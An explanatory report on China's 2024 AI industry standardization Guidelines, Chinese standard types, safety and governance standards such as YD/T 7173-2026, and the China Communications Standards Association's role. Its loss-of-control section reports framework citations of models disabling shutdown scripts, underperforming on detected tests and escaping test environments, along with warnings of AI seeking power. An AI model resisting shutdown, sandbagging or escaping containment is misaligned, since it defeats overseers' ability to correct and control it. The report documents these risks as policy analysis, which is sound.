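# China's 2024 AI industry standardization Guidelines and the role of the China Communications Standards Association

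## What the 2024 Guidelines are and what they require

China's 2024 guidelines for a comprehensive system of AI industry standards (the Guidelines) are the government's plan for the technical standards the industry should have. A standard is a written set of technical requirements that many companies can share, such as what a term means, how to test a chip, or which format a dataset takes. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which leads on the plan, issued it jointly with three other central bodies: the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning; and the Standardization Administration of China, which manages the national standards system. The Guidelines are dated 5 June 2024, and the central government put them online on 2 July.

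*Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a full English version of the Guidelines. The issuers' stated goal is to seize the development opportunities in AI. They say they acted because large models, the kind behind chatbots, had changed the industry and created an urgent need for better standards. *China to formulate over 50 standards for AI sector by 2026* (2024), published by the state news agency Xinhua on the day the Guidelines were released, reported more than 4,500 AI companies and a core industry worth over 578 billion yuan (about $81 billion) in 2023, up 13.9% in a year. The Guidelines are primarily industrial policy, and safety is one of their seven parts.

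### Kinds of Chinese standard and their legal force

How much any of this binds a company depends on the Standardization Law. China's legislature adopted the law in 1988 and revised it on 4 November 2017 by 148 votes to 1, with effect from 1 January 2018, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a page on a website that follows the legislature. An English text is SESEC's *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), from a European project that posts a standards expert in China. The law recognizes national, industry, local, association and enterprise standards. Four kinds matter for AI policy:

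| Kind of standard | Code | Who approves it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national | GB | The State Council (China's cabinet) or a body it authorizes | Compulsory |
| Recommended national | GB/T | The Standardization Administration | Voluntary; the state encourages adoption |
| Industry | YD/T in communications | The ministry for the sector, which files it with the Standardization Administration | Voluntary |
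| Association | T/ | The association itself | Voluntary, or by agreement among members |

The national series also includes guidance documents, coded GB/Z. The government can make a national standard mandatory only to protect human health, the safety of life and property, national security or ecological safety, or to meet the basic needs of economic and social management. A ministry can write an industry standard only where no recommended national standard covers the matter. Association standards are the newest type. Before the 2017 reform, the government held most of the power to set standards, and SESEC's *Standards and legislation in China* concludes that the government still plays the leading role.

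According to its annual report, *年度报告 2014* (2015), the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) is a national non-profit membership body for telecommunications and information technology standards, and the ministry then in charge of the sector approved it on 18 December 2002. CCSA drafts national and industry standards, and the government approves and publishes them, according to Zhao's *China Communication Standards Association (CCSA)* (2018), a presentation from inside the association.

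Companies can choose whether to adopt a recommended standard, but those that do take on legal obligations. A company must disclose the numbers and names of the standards it follows, and its products and services must then meet the technical requirements in them. If they fall short, the company faces civil liability. If a company doesn't disclose its standards, the authorities order it to do so and publicize the failure if it still doesn't. Mandatory standards carry much heavier consequences. Nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product that fails one, and violators risk administrative penalties, an entry in their credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution.

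The Guidelines are a plan for writing standards. They impose no duties or penalties on AI developers, so a developer cannot violate them. Each standard they call for still has to go through the ordinary procedure. Officials first survey demand and assess whether the standard is necessary and practicable. A technical committee of interested parties then drafts the standard and conducts the technical review, officials seek comments, and the competent body approves the result.

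The closing chapter, on measures to support the plan, also contains few firm requirements. The Guidelines promise to build up technical organizations for AI standards, encourage research institutes to train and recruit specialists, and guide industry associations and other bodies in teaching companies about the standards. Companies should also receive guidance to meet the relevant standards in research, design, production, management and testing. The chapter does not name CCSA or any other association, and it contains no budget and no timetable for individual standards.

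Dong Jian, a main drafter of the plan, expects it to constrain companies eventually. Dong directs the information technology research centre at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), under MIIT. In an interview with state television, carried in Huanqiu's *事关人工智能产业标准化建设 最新指南发布!专家解读*, Dong argued that standards keep order in an industry and set the threshold for entering a market, and that safety and governance standards can draw technical red lines. A recommended standard cannot do this alone, because companies can choose whether to follow it. Dong's red lines would need mandatory standards, or regulators who treat a recommended standard as the benchmark.

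### The targets for 2026

The issuers set three numerical targets for 2026:

- more than 50 new national and industry standards;
- more than 1,000 companies engaged in promoting and applying standards;
- participation in the drafting of at least 20 international standards.

Association standards, including those published by CCSA, do not count toward the first target. The text gives no start date for the count, no split between national and industry standards, and no share for any of the seven parts, so fifty standards on chips and factories would meet the target just as fifty on safety would. The Chinese original, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南* (2024), uses the phrase "50项以上", which can mean either "50 or more" or "more than 50".

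The target for companies is even vaguer. In CSET's translation, the 1,000 companies are to carry out the promotion and implementation themselves. In its summary of the final text, SESEC writes that they are to take part in official publicity sessions, which authorities or institutes usually organize. The Chinese wording is closer to CSET's version, but it doesn't specify what a company must do to count toward the target. The international target is also vague, since "participation" could cover anything from leading a project to sending comments on a draft.

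A large total is therefore weak evidence by itself. Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026) reports that in August 2026 MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin said China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, but it gives no breakdown by kind.

### Four layers of industry, seven parts of the standards system

Before listing any standards, the Guidelines divide the AI industry into four layers. The basic layer, at the bottom, consists of computing power, algorithms and data. The framework layer above it consists of the deep learning frameworks and tools that developers use to build models. The model layer comes next and consists chiefly of large models. The top layer is the application layer, where businesses use AI in particular industries.

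The seven parts of the standards system only roughly match the industry's layers. Development frameworks form their own layer of the industry but are one of eight headings under basic support. Large models make up most of another layer but are one of twelve headings under key technologies.

The basic general purpose part covers vocabulary, reference architectures, testing, management and sustainability. It lists a standard for evaluating the energy efficiency of AI systems. The basic support part covers data services, chips, sensors, computing equipment, computing centres and system software. For example, the Guidelines call for a unified programming interface for AI chips, which could make it easier to move software between different makers' chips.

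The twelve key technologies range from machine learning to embodied AI, which acts through a robot or other physical body. The entry on speech technology includes methods for detecting deepfakes. The fourth part, intelligent products and services, covers robots, vehicles, mobile devices, digital humans (computer-generated characters that can talk and move) and AI services. It includes technical requirements for "model-as-a-service" platforms, which let customers use a model without running it themselves.

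The fifth part, "Empowering new-style industrialization," covers standards for AI in manufacturing. "New-style industrialization" is the official term for modernizing industry. The standards cover work from research and design through pilot testing and production to marketing and management, with additional ones for raw materials, consumer goods and industrial equipment. One standard is for virtual pilot testing, in which a manufacturer first tries out a process in simulation.

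The sixth part, on industry applications, is the least detailed. It is a single sentence listing eleven fields for standards research, such as healthcare, finance and agriculture, and it gets no more specific than "standards for smart healthcare". The seventh part covers safety and governance, with subjects ranging from data security to ethics review.

These are mostly topics, and few are close to a finished title. The Guidelines do not assign any topic to a particular committee or rank the topics by urgency, so later planners have a lot of room to choose which standards to write first.

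### What changed from the 2020 guide and the January 2024 draft

The Guidelines overhaul an August 2020 plan, available in English as AGORA's *National New Generation AI Standards System Construction Guide* (2020). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, labels the guide as proposed and not yet enacted. That looks like a mistake, because SESEC's account of the January 2024 draft described the guide as issued in 2020 and still in force.

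The 2020 guide had softer goals. It called for preparatory research on more than 20 key standards by 2021. By 2023, it sought an initial standards system emphasizing data, algorithms, systems and services, and a platform for testing and verification. It set no target for the number of finished standards. The 2024 target of more than 50 is a real change because outsiders can count the standards.

The 2020 system had eight parts. In the January 2024 draft, MIIT reduced them to six by merging supporting technologies with basic software and hardware and combining the two parts on technologies into one. The issuers then added a part on industrialization, so the final text has seven.

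The list of key technologies grew from 11 in the 2020 guide to 12 in the 2024 Guidelines. SESEC reported growth from 5 to 12, but that counts only the 2020 guide's five "general purpose" technologies and leaves out six "niche" ones listed in another part. The selection changed far more, with quantum computing, brain-inspired computing and virtual reality losing their headings and large models, intelligent agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) and embodied AI gaining them.

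The draft came from a single MIIT office, the Science and Technology Department, which took public comments from 17 to 31 January 2024. It had the three targets that survive in the final text and a fourth, that at least 60% of research projects in government plans for shared key technologies and for application development should produce standards. The English in CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) is easy to misread as saying that such projects should make up 60% of all standards. The Chinese draft, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南*, clearly uses the percentage for the share of projects with a standard among their results. The four issuers dropped this target, the only one that tied standards to the output of research programmes, and kept a general aim of closer links between standards and innovation.

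Manufacturing gained the most coverage between the January draft and the July final text. The draft gave it one heading among the industry applications, with examples such as large models for industrial settings. The final text gave it its own section, with separate items for each stage of production. The final text also dropped smart homes, which had a paragraph in the draft, from the list of applications, and kept smart cities and scientific computing without their descriptions.

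The final text also makes some smaller additions: model-as-a-service platforms under AI services, data collection under the data standards, and basic network communications and data storage under the standards for computing centres. Network communications are CCSA's own field, but the text doesn't connect that addition with the association.

A change in the closing chapter may have more effect on who does the standardization work. In the draft, MIIT proposed making better use of the existing National AI Standardization General Working Group, guided by MIIT and the Standardization Administration. The final text omits the group and refers only to establishing and improving technical organizations for AI standards. That wording leaves room for new committees, and SESEC reported that MIIT also published a plan for its own committee on AI industry standards, with a secretariat at the China Academy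 of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry.

The passages on safety and governance hardly changed. Both versions list the same topics, and the most noticeable edit is an added comma that turns "network technology and system security" into "network, technology and system security".

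## What the safety and governance part covers

The seventh part of the Guidelines has two paragraphs, one on safety and security and one on governance. CSET explains in a note to its translation that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). The heading therefore covers both a chatbot that gives dangerous advice by mistake and a hacker who steals the model behind it. The safety and security requirements apply to the whole life cycle of AI technology, products and services, and the governance paragraph calls for ethical requirements over the same span.

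The issuers name the items but don't define them. The table gives their usual meanings in the field.

| Item | Plain meaning |
|---|---|
| **Safety and security** | |
| Basic safety | Minimum requirements on which more specific standards can build |
| Data, algorithms and models | Keeping illegal or poisoned data out of training, and protecting models from theft and tampering |
| Networks, technology and systems | Securing the computers, software and connections on which AI runs |
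| Management and services | How a company organizes its safety work, and what outside safety firms should provide |
| Testing and evaluation | How to check whether a system is safe |
| Safety labelling | Probably safe practice in labelling training data |
| Content identifiers | Marks showing that AI produced a text, image or recording |
| Products and applications | Safety in a particular product or use |
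| **Governance** | |
| Robustness | The system keeps working under unusual conditions or attack |
| Reliability | It consistently does what its makers intended |
| Traceability | Investigators can reconstruct how a result came about |
| Governance support technology | Tools for supervising AI |
| Ethical risk assessment | Judging in advance whom a system could harm or wrong |
| Fairness | The system doesn't discriminate between groups without good reason |
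| Explainability | People can understand why it produced a result |
| Ethics review | A committee examines a project before or during development |

### Standards for the safety items

Content identifiers have the strongest legal backing. The mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025, in force since 1 September 2025, sets out how to label AI-generated content and is a technical red line of the kind Dong Jian described. It covers explicit labels that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on an image, and implicit labels in the file's metadata that software can read.

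TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, was also pursuing labelling, separately from the Guidelines. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) called for standards and regulations on both explicit and implicit labels. Labelling solves only part of the problem, because readers can know that a machine produced a statement without knowing whether it is true.

For basic safety, the main example is GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended, not mandatory, national standard for generative AI services. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* is an English version of the final text, which has far more detail on good practice than an earlier draft. For example, developers should have procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless they have explicit permission. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce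 the stricter measures while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly.

More national standards followed in October 2026, when the market regulator released a batch of 515 standards and guidance documents, according to the state television report *涉安全生产、高新技术等领域 一批国家标准发布* (2026). Sixteen of them concern AI, humanoid robots and industrial robots, including the safety of AI systems. The report lists these under high technology, separately from the batch's mandatory standards on matters such as fire safety, vehicle data and pressure cookers.

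A proposed industry standard for network and system security covers sharing threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit. A common format could help a company that discovers a new way of tricking a model to warn others quickly. GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publicly solicits opinions* (2025) reported in November 2025 that MIIT was seeking comments on plans for 325 industry standards, including this one. The standard was still at the planning stage, well before approval of a finished text.

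For products and applications, TC260's secretariat published *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the secure use of AI, in January 2026. Its drafters include CESI, two of the largest state banks, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and public bodies from health, education and transport. This range suits a guide to using AI, because a bank or hospital can create risks with a model that another company built. As a practice guide, the document offers advice and is not itself a national standard.

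Testing may be the hardest item to standardize. CAICT acknowledged in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that AI is harder to test for safety than traditional networks and data systems, and that defences are still at an exploratory stage. It is much harder for a committee to specify a test that covers everything a general-purpose model might do than to specify a label's format.

### New standards for AI agents

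The Guidelines place AI agents under key technologies, but agents also raise security and traceability questions. An agent can open files, query a database or make a purchase, so a mistake can have consequences before anyone reads its output.

In June 2026 the authorities published seven national standards on connecting agents to one another. They cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent description, agent discovery, interaction, and tool use. 赵 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, reported for Xinhua that the series also establishes common identity checks and a way to trace agents' activity throughout. The main commercial benefit is that companies can reuse standard components and spend less on custom development. The identity codes matter more for governance, because investigators can't hold anyone responsible for an agent's action without knowing whose agent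 it was.

MIIT official Fan Bin described the preparatory work in *工信部：将加速“人工智能+”系列标准落地工业、交通、医疗* (2026), a Beijing News report. More than 100 experts from over 70 companies, universities and institutes took part, and the drafters received and adopted more than 600 comments. More than 50 companies were already running pilots. Fan said the ministry would next advance standards on privacy protection, risk control, safety and ethics.

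Standards for auditing AI agents and for agent transactions are also still missing, CESI vice-president Liu Xiangang said at a meeting in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (2026). An audit standard could specify which records an agent must keep and how an outsider can check them. A transaction standard could cover purchases, sales and payments that agents make on someone's behalf.

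MIIT has also proposed industry standards for how agents connect to other software. DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026) reported in October that the ministry's seventh batch of projects for the year included security requirements for applications of the Model Context Protocol, as well as a classification of agent interfaces and basic requirements for them. The protocol, introduced by the US company Anthropic, is an open set of rules for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. DoNews warned that connections without clear limits could increase the risk of data leaks, unauthorized actions and operating errors. For instance, an assistant that needs to read one folder may get access to a company's whole file system.

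DoNews also lists "AI safety governance" as though it were a separate project, but it may be only a series name, because the title of YD/T 7173-2026 begins with the same words. The DoNews report covers proposals that MIIT had put out for comment, so companies had no finished requirements to follow.

### Ethics review

The governance half has produced a regulation as well as standards. The draft of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* required companies, universities and other organizations that create AI to set up ethics review committees or pay for outside review. CSET's introduction to its translation says the committees are meant to confirm that the technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. The government released a final trial version in April 2026.

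This gives ethics review a firmer basis than the Guidelines could. A regulation can require an organization to hold a review, and a standard can then specify how, such as what evidence a committee should examine. CSET's description also shows that "ethics" here has a political side, which English-speaking readers might not expect from a list that includes fairness and explainability.

### YD/T 7173-2026: managing the risks of an AI system

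The industry standard YD/T 7173-2026, "Artificial intelligence: safety governance: capability requirements for system risk management", turns much of this part of the Guidelines into a procedure companies can follow. 宋 (2026), in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, reported for the business news outlet Yicai that CAICT drafted the standard with 22 universities, research institutes and technology companies. MIIT approved it in July 2026, CAICT published an explanation on 11 August, and the standard took effect on 1 November. It applies to organizations that develop or use AI.

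The requirements cover how an organization assigns responsibility for risk, how it runs the process, and how well it can protect its systems. The standard supplies a risk checklist, a table of assessment methods, an assessment report, and a response report. CAICT wants companies to look for problems before an accident instead of repairing the damage afterwards.

The checklist groups sources of risk into categories and matches them with the abilities needed to control those risks. One category, the safety of application services, includes failing to tell people about a model's abilities and limits, processing personal information without consent, and generating false information that spreads widely without a label.

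The departments that develop or apply the system must then analyse each risk they have found and grade its impact:

- **Low** includes limited property loss or reputational damage to the organization or to another one.
- **Medium** and **high** fall in between.
- **Severe** includes a shutdown of key business, a leak of key data, serious property damage or a complete loss of reputation.

A second classification divides unacceptable risks, which the standard calls hidden dangers, into major, moderate and general. CAICT's public explanation, as 宋 relays it, does not describe the boundaries between these classes or show how they relate to the four grades. This gap matters because a company could assess a risk carefully and still set a generous threshold for what it will accept.

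The standard also requires protection in eight respects: reliability, controllability, security, fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy protection and accountability. The report gives specific measures for three of them:

- For **reliability**, the system must use a value alignment mechanism, meaning a method of shaping its behaviour to fit intended goals and ethical norms. This should reduce harmful or inappropriate output.
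- For **transparency**, it must carry explicit and implicit labels or watermarks so that people don't mistake generated content for something else.
- For **accountability**, the organization must introduce model audits that independently verify how the system runs and what it produces, with a channel for outside supervision.

The other five are only named. The three measures also differ in how easily an outsider could check them. An inspector can see whether an image has a label. An inspector can also easily confirm that a company has some alignment mechanism, but that is little evidence of how well the mechanism works. "Must" applies only to organizations that have chosen to adopt the standard. CAICT plans trials in fields such as finance and healthcare, which should show whether the procedure changes what companies do.

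It is unclear whether MIIT/TC1 or CCSA is responsible for the standard. CAICT's leading role suggests MIIT/TC1, the AI standards committee that MIIT set up in December 2024, because CAICT houses its secretariat. MIIT's plan for the committee, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, includes identifying and preventing AI risks in its field of work. But the YD/T code covers the whole communications sector, and CCSA also drafts standards for that sector.

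### An illustration: a chatbot spreads a false recall notice

In this invented case, a pharmacy chain's customer chatbot wrongly tells several people that a manufacturer has recalled a common medicine. Its answers carry no AI label, and customers share screenshots online.

CAICT had already set out a sequence for such cases in *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024): establish a governance system, then identify, assess and respond to risks. YD/T 7173-2026 uses a similar sequence.

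*Identification.* Ideally, the chain's staff go through the checklist before the chatbot opens to the public. Under application services, they find the entry for false information that spreads widely without a label. They also check whether the chatbot tells customers about its limits, another entry in the same category.

To grade the risk, the staff consider the likely damage, including damage to others. If a false notice would cost the manufacturer a few sales, the risk is low. If it could destroy the manufacturer's reputation or halt the pharmacy's main business, the risk is severe. Many realistic cases fall between these, and the staff would have to justify a medium or high grade in their assessment report. They must also decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they class it as a major, moderate or general hidden danger.

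*Response.* The chain adds a visible label to each answer and an implicit one to any file the chatbot produces. It improves the model to reduce fabricated facts, and might block any statement about a recall that doesn't match an official notice. An independent auditor then checks the results. The staff record all this in the response report.

The label is the easiest of these measures, but it wouldn't have corrected the false recall notice. A customer could still read a properly labelled answer and stop taking a necessary medicine. The chain also can't use a low risk grade to justify omitting labels that the mandatory national standard requires.

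### Loss of control and dangerous capabilities

The seventh part has no item on AI escaping human control, and none that calls for testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human help. This is a gap, because the Guidelines cite the rise of large models as a reason for new standards.

The Guidelines don't call for any committee to find out when a model becomes too dangerous to release, but they don't prohibit that work. The diagram of the standards system in CSET's translation has a box marked "Other" beside safety and governance. A committee could also fit capability tests under safety testing, or under the evaluation methods listed for large models. The entry on agents mentions autonomous operation, but it is among the technical requirements for making agents work.

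Other Chinese documents do address these risks. TC260 published the first version of its framework in September 2024, two months after the Guidelines. It warned that AI could one day acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. It also warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its proposals included keeping sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets, tracing the end use of AI systems, and registering systems whose computing and reasoning abilities pass a threshold.

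TC260 revised the framework in 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the new version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Anyone can download and alter an open-source model, so its developer can't stop users from removing the safeguards.

The current version is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The government issued it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework treats some of these dangers as present problems, citing industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It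 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task might start a cyberattack on its own initiative. The preface describes early signs that AI is improving itself, which could take the speed and direction of development beyond human control.

One principle in version 3.0 is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. The wording closely follows a July speech by President Xi Jinping, which Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) quotes. The framework also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents and calls for China to work on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks. On the day the framework was released, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at Anthropic were warning about.

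The Guidelines therefore don't show that Chinese officials ignore advanced risks. The Cyberspace Administration, one of the four bodies behind the Guidelines, also oversaw the work on version 3.0. The most likely explanation is that officials left the subject to the cybersecurity committee, though the Guidelines don't say so.

A framework describes risks and suggests measures, but it isn't a numbered national or industry standard that a company can declare it follows and then has to meet. In January 2025, TC260 sought comments on a draft system of AI security standards intended to support the first framework (SESEC, 2025). The draft links planned standards to the framework's categories of risk, so the framework's warnings could lead to technical requirements.

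YD/T 7173-2026 takes a somewhat similar approach. Controllability is one of its eight properties, and 宋 mentions agents going out of control among the problems that have emerged. However, the examples reported for its grades all concern losses to organizations, so they offer little help in judging a model that could teach someone to make a pathogen, where most of the victims would have no connection with the developer.

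A standard on loss of control would have to be much more specific. Its drafters would have to decide how testers issue a shutdown command, how often a model may fail to shut down, and what a developer must do after a failure. They would also need a way to detect a model that behaves well only because it has recognized the test.

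## What work falls to the China Communications Standards Association

The Guidelines assign no task specifically to CCSA. The closing chapter's general call for stronger technical organizations could include it, as could the plan to train companies in the standards. In CSET's translation, that training is the job of industry associations, standardization organizations and national innovation bases for technical standards. CCSA fits the first two categories because it is an association and runs standards committees, but many other bodies also qualify.

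In its covering notice for a sister guide on smart manufacturing, *国家智能制造标准体系建设指南（2024版）* (2025), MIIT asked local authorities, relevant industry associations and standardization organizations to carry out the guide. A notice like that would reach CCSA, but it wouldn't specify which standards the association should write. CCSA's share of the work comes from later arrangements between it and MIIT, mostly through a committee that was still a proposal when the Guidelines appeared.

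### MIIT's own committee

MIIT published its plan for an AI standards committee on 1 July 2024, one day before the Guidelines went online. CCSA (2024) put the news at the top of its August newsletter. The committee, now MIIT/TC1, has five areas of work:

- general foundations, such as terms and testing;
- supporting technology, such as datasets, hardware and software platforms;
- large models, both general and for particular industries;
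- the operation and management of models in use;
- safety governance, including risk prevention, ethics, data security and information security.

In its proposal for the committee, MIIT also put the most urgent standards first, starting with shared standards for large models. The Guidelines set no order of priority. The ministry offered seats to associations, companies, universities and research institutes. It wanted the committee to work with alliances, associations and local governments on training companies, so MIIT/TC1 shares the one job that the Guidelines expressly give to associations.

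The committee has 41 members. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) lists managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among them. The committee first met in Beijing on 27 December 2024 and approved a charter, procedures for drafting and revising standards, and priorities for 2025, according to Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee* (2024). CAICT hosts the secretariat and provides its funding.

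A year later, MIIT/TC1 had eight working groups and more than 800 member organizations, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. By April 2026 it had more than 1,000 members. These organizations presumably take part through the working groups, since the committee itself is much smaller.

The work moved quickly. MIIT's *2024年第九批行业标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）* (2024), a draft plan from just before the Guidelines, contains 12 proposed industry standards on AI, all under CESI. Nine months later, MIIT's *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）* (2025) contains 46.

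| Responsible body | AI projects, June 2024 draft | AI projects, March 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| CESI | 12 | 11 |
| MIIT/TC1 | Not yet founded | 27 |
| National committee on pig iron and ferroalloys | 0 | 8 |
| CCSA | 0 | 0 |

CAICT is among the drafters of all 27 projects under MIIT/TC1. Five more projects, on humanoid robots, also went to the new committee. These are single batches, and CCSA still handles many industry standards in other fields. But within three months of the committee's first meeting, MIIT preferred it to CCSA for AI standards.

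### The preparatory work of TC602

CCSA founded TC602, its committee for AI technology and standards promotion, in March 2018, long before MIIT had its own AI committee. TC602 works with industries such as telecommunications, finance and car-making. Its main job now is to find out what companies need and work out possible requirements before a formal project begins.

SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026) covers a meeting in Wuhan on 9 April 2026, where Nan Xinsheng, vice chair of TC602, described how the committee's work can lead to a standard. TC602 has 14 working groups and had just issued a call for preparatory papers. Once a result is mature, it can support an industry standard at MIIT/TC1 or become an association standard that CCSA issues itself.

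Only an industry standard counts toward the target of 50, but an association standard can appear sooner. MIIT allowed 24 months for each AI project in its June 2024 draft and 12 months in its March 2025 draft. The China Electronics Standardization Association, a separate body, allows only six months for the AI association standards in its *中国电子工业标准化技术协会2024年第十一批团体标准项目汇总表* (2025). CCSA's schedules may differ, but an association doesn't have to wait for a ministry to approve its standards.

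Testing can also give an association standard some commercial weight, because customers can ask for a certificate even though no law requires it. CCSA has completed 41 database standards in a programme that extends to databases built on large AI models. It authorized a CAICT institute to check companies against one of these standards, which covers how well an organization runs its databases. CCSA reported that Nan, who was also its deputy secretary-general, handed the first certificate in July 2024 to an information company that had reached level four.

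TC602 and MIIT/TC1 held their meetings in the same week in July 2025. Wen Ku, CCSA's chairman, told participants that the two committees had coordinated their preliminary review of standards and clearly divided their responsibilities, according to SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications* (2025). The preliminary review should let the committees spot duplicate proposals before anyone drafts them. In SESEC's account, TC602 contributes its contacts across industries, and MIIT/TC1 is responsible for writing and revising industry standards. The committees also planned joint seminars, pilot projects and training.

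Some of the same people work in both MIIT/TC1 and CCSA. Wen Ku is chairman of CCSA and an adviser to MIIT/TC1. Wei Kai, MIIT/TC1's secretary-general, directs the AI institute at CAICT, whose staff also draft standards inside CCSA. This overlap makes coordination easier, but it also means that Wen was describing an arrangement between two bodies in which he holds roles.

The Wuhan meeting was the 17th plenary of the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), another body in this network. SESEC expects AIIA to be a critical link between companies and MIIT because it can explain to each what the other wants. At the meeting, AIIA opened three working groups, on AI-native technologies, intelligent transport and autonomous driving, and intelligent terminals (phones and other devices that run AI).

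### Drafting in CCSA's older committees

Besides doing preparatory research on AI, CCSA continues to draft industry standards directly through its older committees. Under their established procedure, a group writes a draft for comments and revises it into a draft for review, and members decide at a meeting whether to pass it. National standards need a further step. A CCSA group on connected-vehicle security finished three in early 2025, and the texts then went to TC485, the national committee for communications standards (CCSA, 2025). The same group had nine industry standards in progress.

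The clearest example in AI is a draft on the security of AI terminals. It belongs to TC11, CCSA's committee for mobile internet applications and terminals, which dates from 2010. CAICT's terminal laboratory wrote the draft for comments, and TC11's terminal group discussed it in Yichang on 15 April 2026 (CAICT, 2026).

The draft covers the security of models, agents, data and the environment in which they run. Several requirements concern AI that runs on the device instead of on a company's servers. For example, when a phone adjusts its model using the owner's data, that adjustment needs protection. An agent has to prove its identity and stay within its access rights, so that an agent asked to book a restaurant doesn't open the owner's bank app. The draft also covers the isolation of chips that speed up AI calculations, the protection of data from collection to deletion, and the compliance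 of generated content with the rules.

Engineers from Honor, OPPO, vivo, ZTE, Tencent and Douyin commented on the text, as did Apple and Samsung. They focused on definitions, room for different technical designs, and the balance between security and convenience. They also discussed which party should be responsible for which security function, a hard question for a phone because different companies may make the chip, the operating system and the agent. CAICT does not report how the group settled any of these points, and the text still had to go through review and approval.

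A CCSA committee was drafting an AI industry standard, the Yichang draft, more than a year after MIIT/TC1 began work, so the division of labour is not simply that TC602 prepares and MIIT/TC1 writes the industry standards. The draft also shares a series name with the risk management standard YD/T 7173-2026, so the series name doesn't identify the responsible committee. The most likely dividing line is subject matter, with MIIT/TC1 covering general AI technology and the CCSA committees that already cover phones and networks also covering the AI inside them.

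CCSA's plans for 2026 are consistent with this but very broad. At its annual work meeting on 22 January, Wen Ku gave the association four priorities: follow the technological frontier, protect quality and safety, promote the use of standards, and deepen international cooperation. SESEC's *CCSA Sets Key Work Directions for 2026* (2026) adds that members proposed more investment in AI. CCSA is still a communications body, and AI is one of several subjects it covers. Xi Guohua, who chairs its strategic guidance committee, placed AI beside 6G, the next-generation internet and transmission networks.

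In July 2024, CCSA hosted the 18th meeting of Chinese, Japanese and Korean telecommunications standards bodies in Dunhuang, where the strategic discussion was about AI. CCSA reported that all sides took the safety and trustworthiness of AI seriously and were still exploring how companies should write standards for it.

### From proposal to publication: benchmark tests for embodied AI

The benchmark standard for embodied AI shows how the MIIT/TC1 route works from start to finish. It began as project 2024-1328T-YD, in which "2024" refers to MIIT's 2024 programme and "YD" marks a communications standard.

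In its *2024年第六批行业标准制修订计划* (2024), MIIT says it looks for standards that an industry urgently needs, that meet market demand and that fit the plan for their field. It marks the important ones with one to five stars, and it lists projects in the priority areas of a standards-system plan first. The Guidelines are such a plan, and embodied AI is one of their twelve key technologies. Covering a topic in the Guidelines can therefore help a proposal get selected.

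CAICT then drafted the test method with more than 40 other organizations. At the same time, they built a library of over 10,000 test tasks, along with software for generating simulations and calculating scores. The tasks belong to 300 types from factories, homes, shops and logistics, according to state television's *具身智能领域首个行业标准正式发布* (2026).

The standard sets out how to prepare the test environment, assemble the tasks, run the test and calculate the results. It covers basic abilities, reasoning, and the full process from perceiving a situation to acting on it. Testers can use a static simulation, a dynamic simulation, a real environment or a combination. Testing in a real environment matters because a robot that stacks boxes perfectly in a simulation may still drop them in a warehouse.

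By 31 December 2025 the text was final and awaiting the ministry's approval. CAICT had already used it for a first round of testing, with nine real-world scenarios, seven types of robot and six companies. Early trials can expose an unworkable requirement before it becomes official. Because CAICT led the drafting, houses the secretariat of the committee that handled the standard, and runs the tests, companies whose robots score badly may reasonably want a second laboratory to test them.

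The standard, which MIIT approved as YD/T 6770-2026, came out on 26 March 2026 with effect from 1 June. The People's Daily's *具身智能领域首份行业标准发布* (2026) called it the first industry standard for embodied AI. Wei Kai gave the commercial reasons for it in Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026). China had more than 140 makers of humanoid robots and over 330 models, but a change of component or surroundings could easily make a system fail. A common test should help buyers tell real capability from a stunt. Wei also hoped other countries would adopt the standard, which would make Chinese robots easier to sell abroad.

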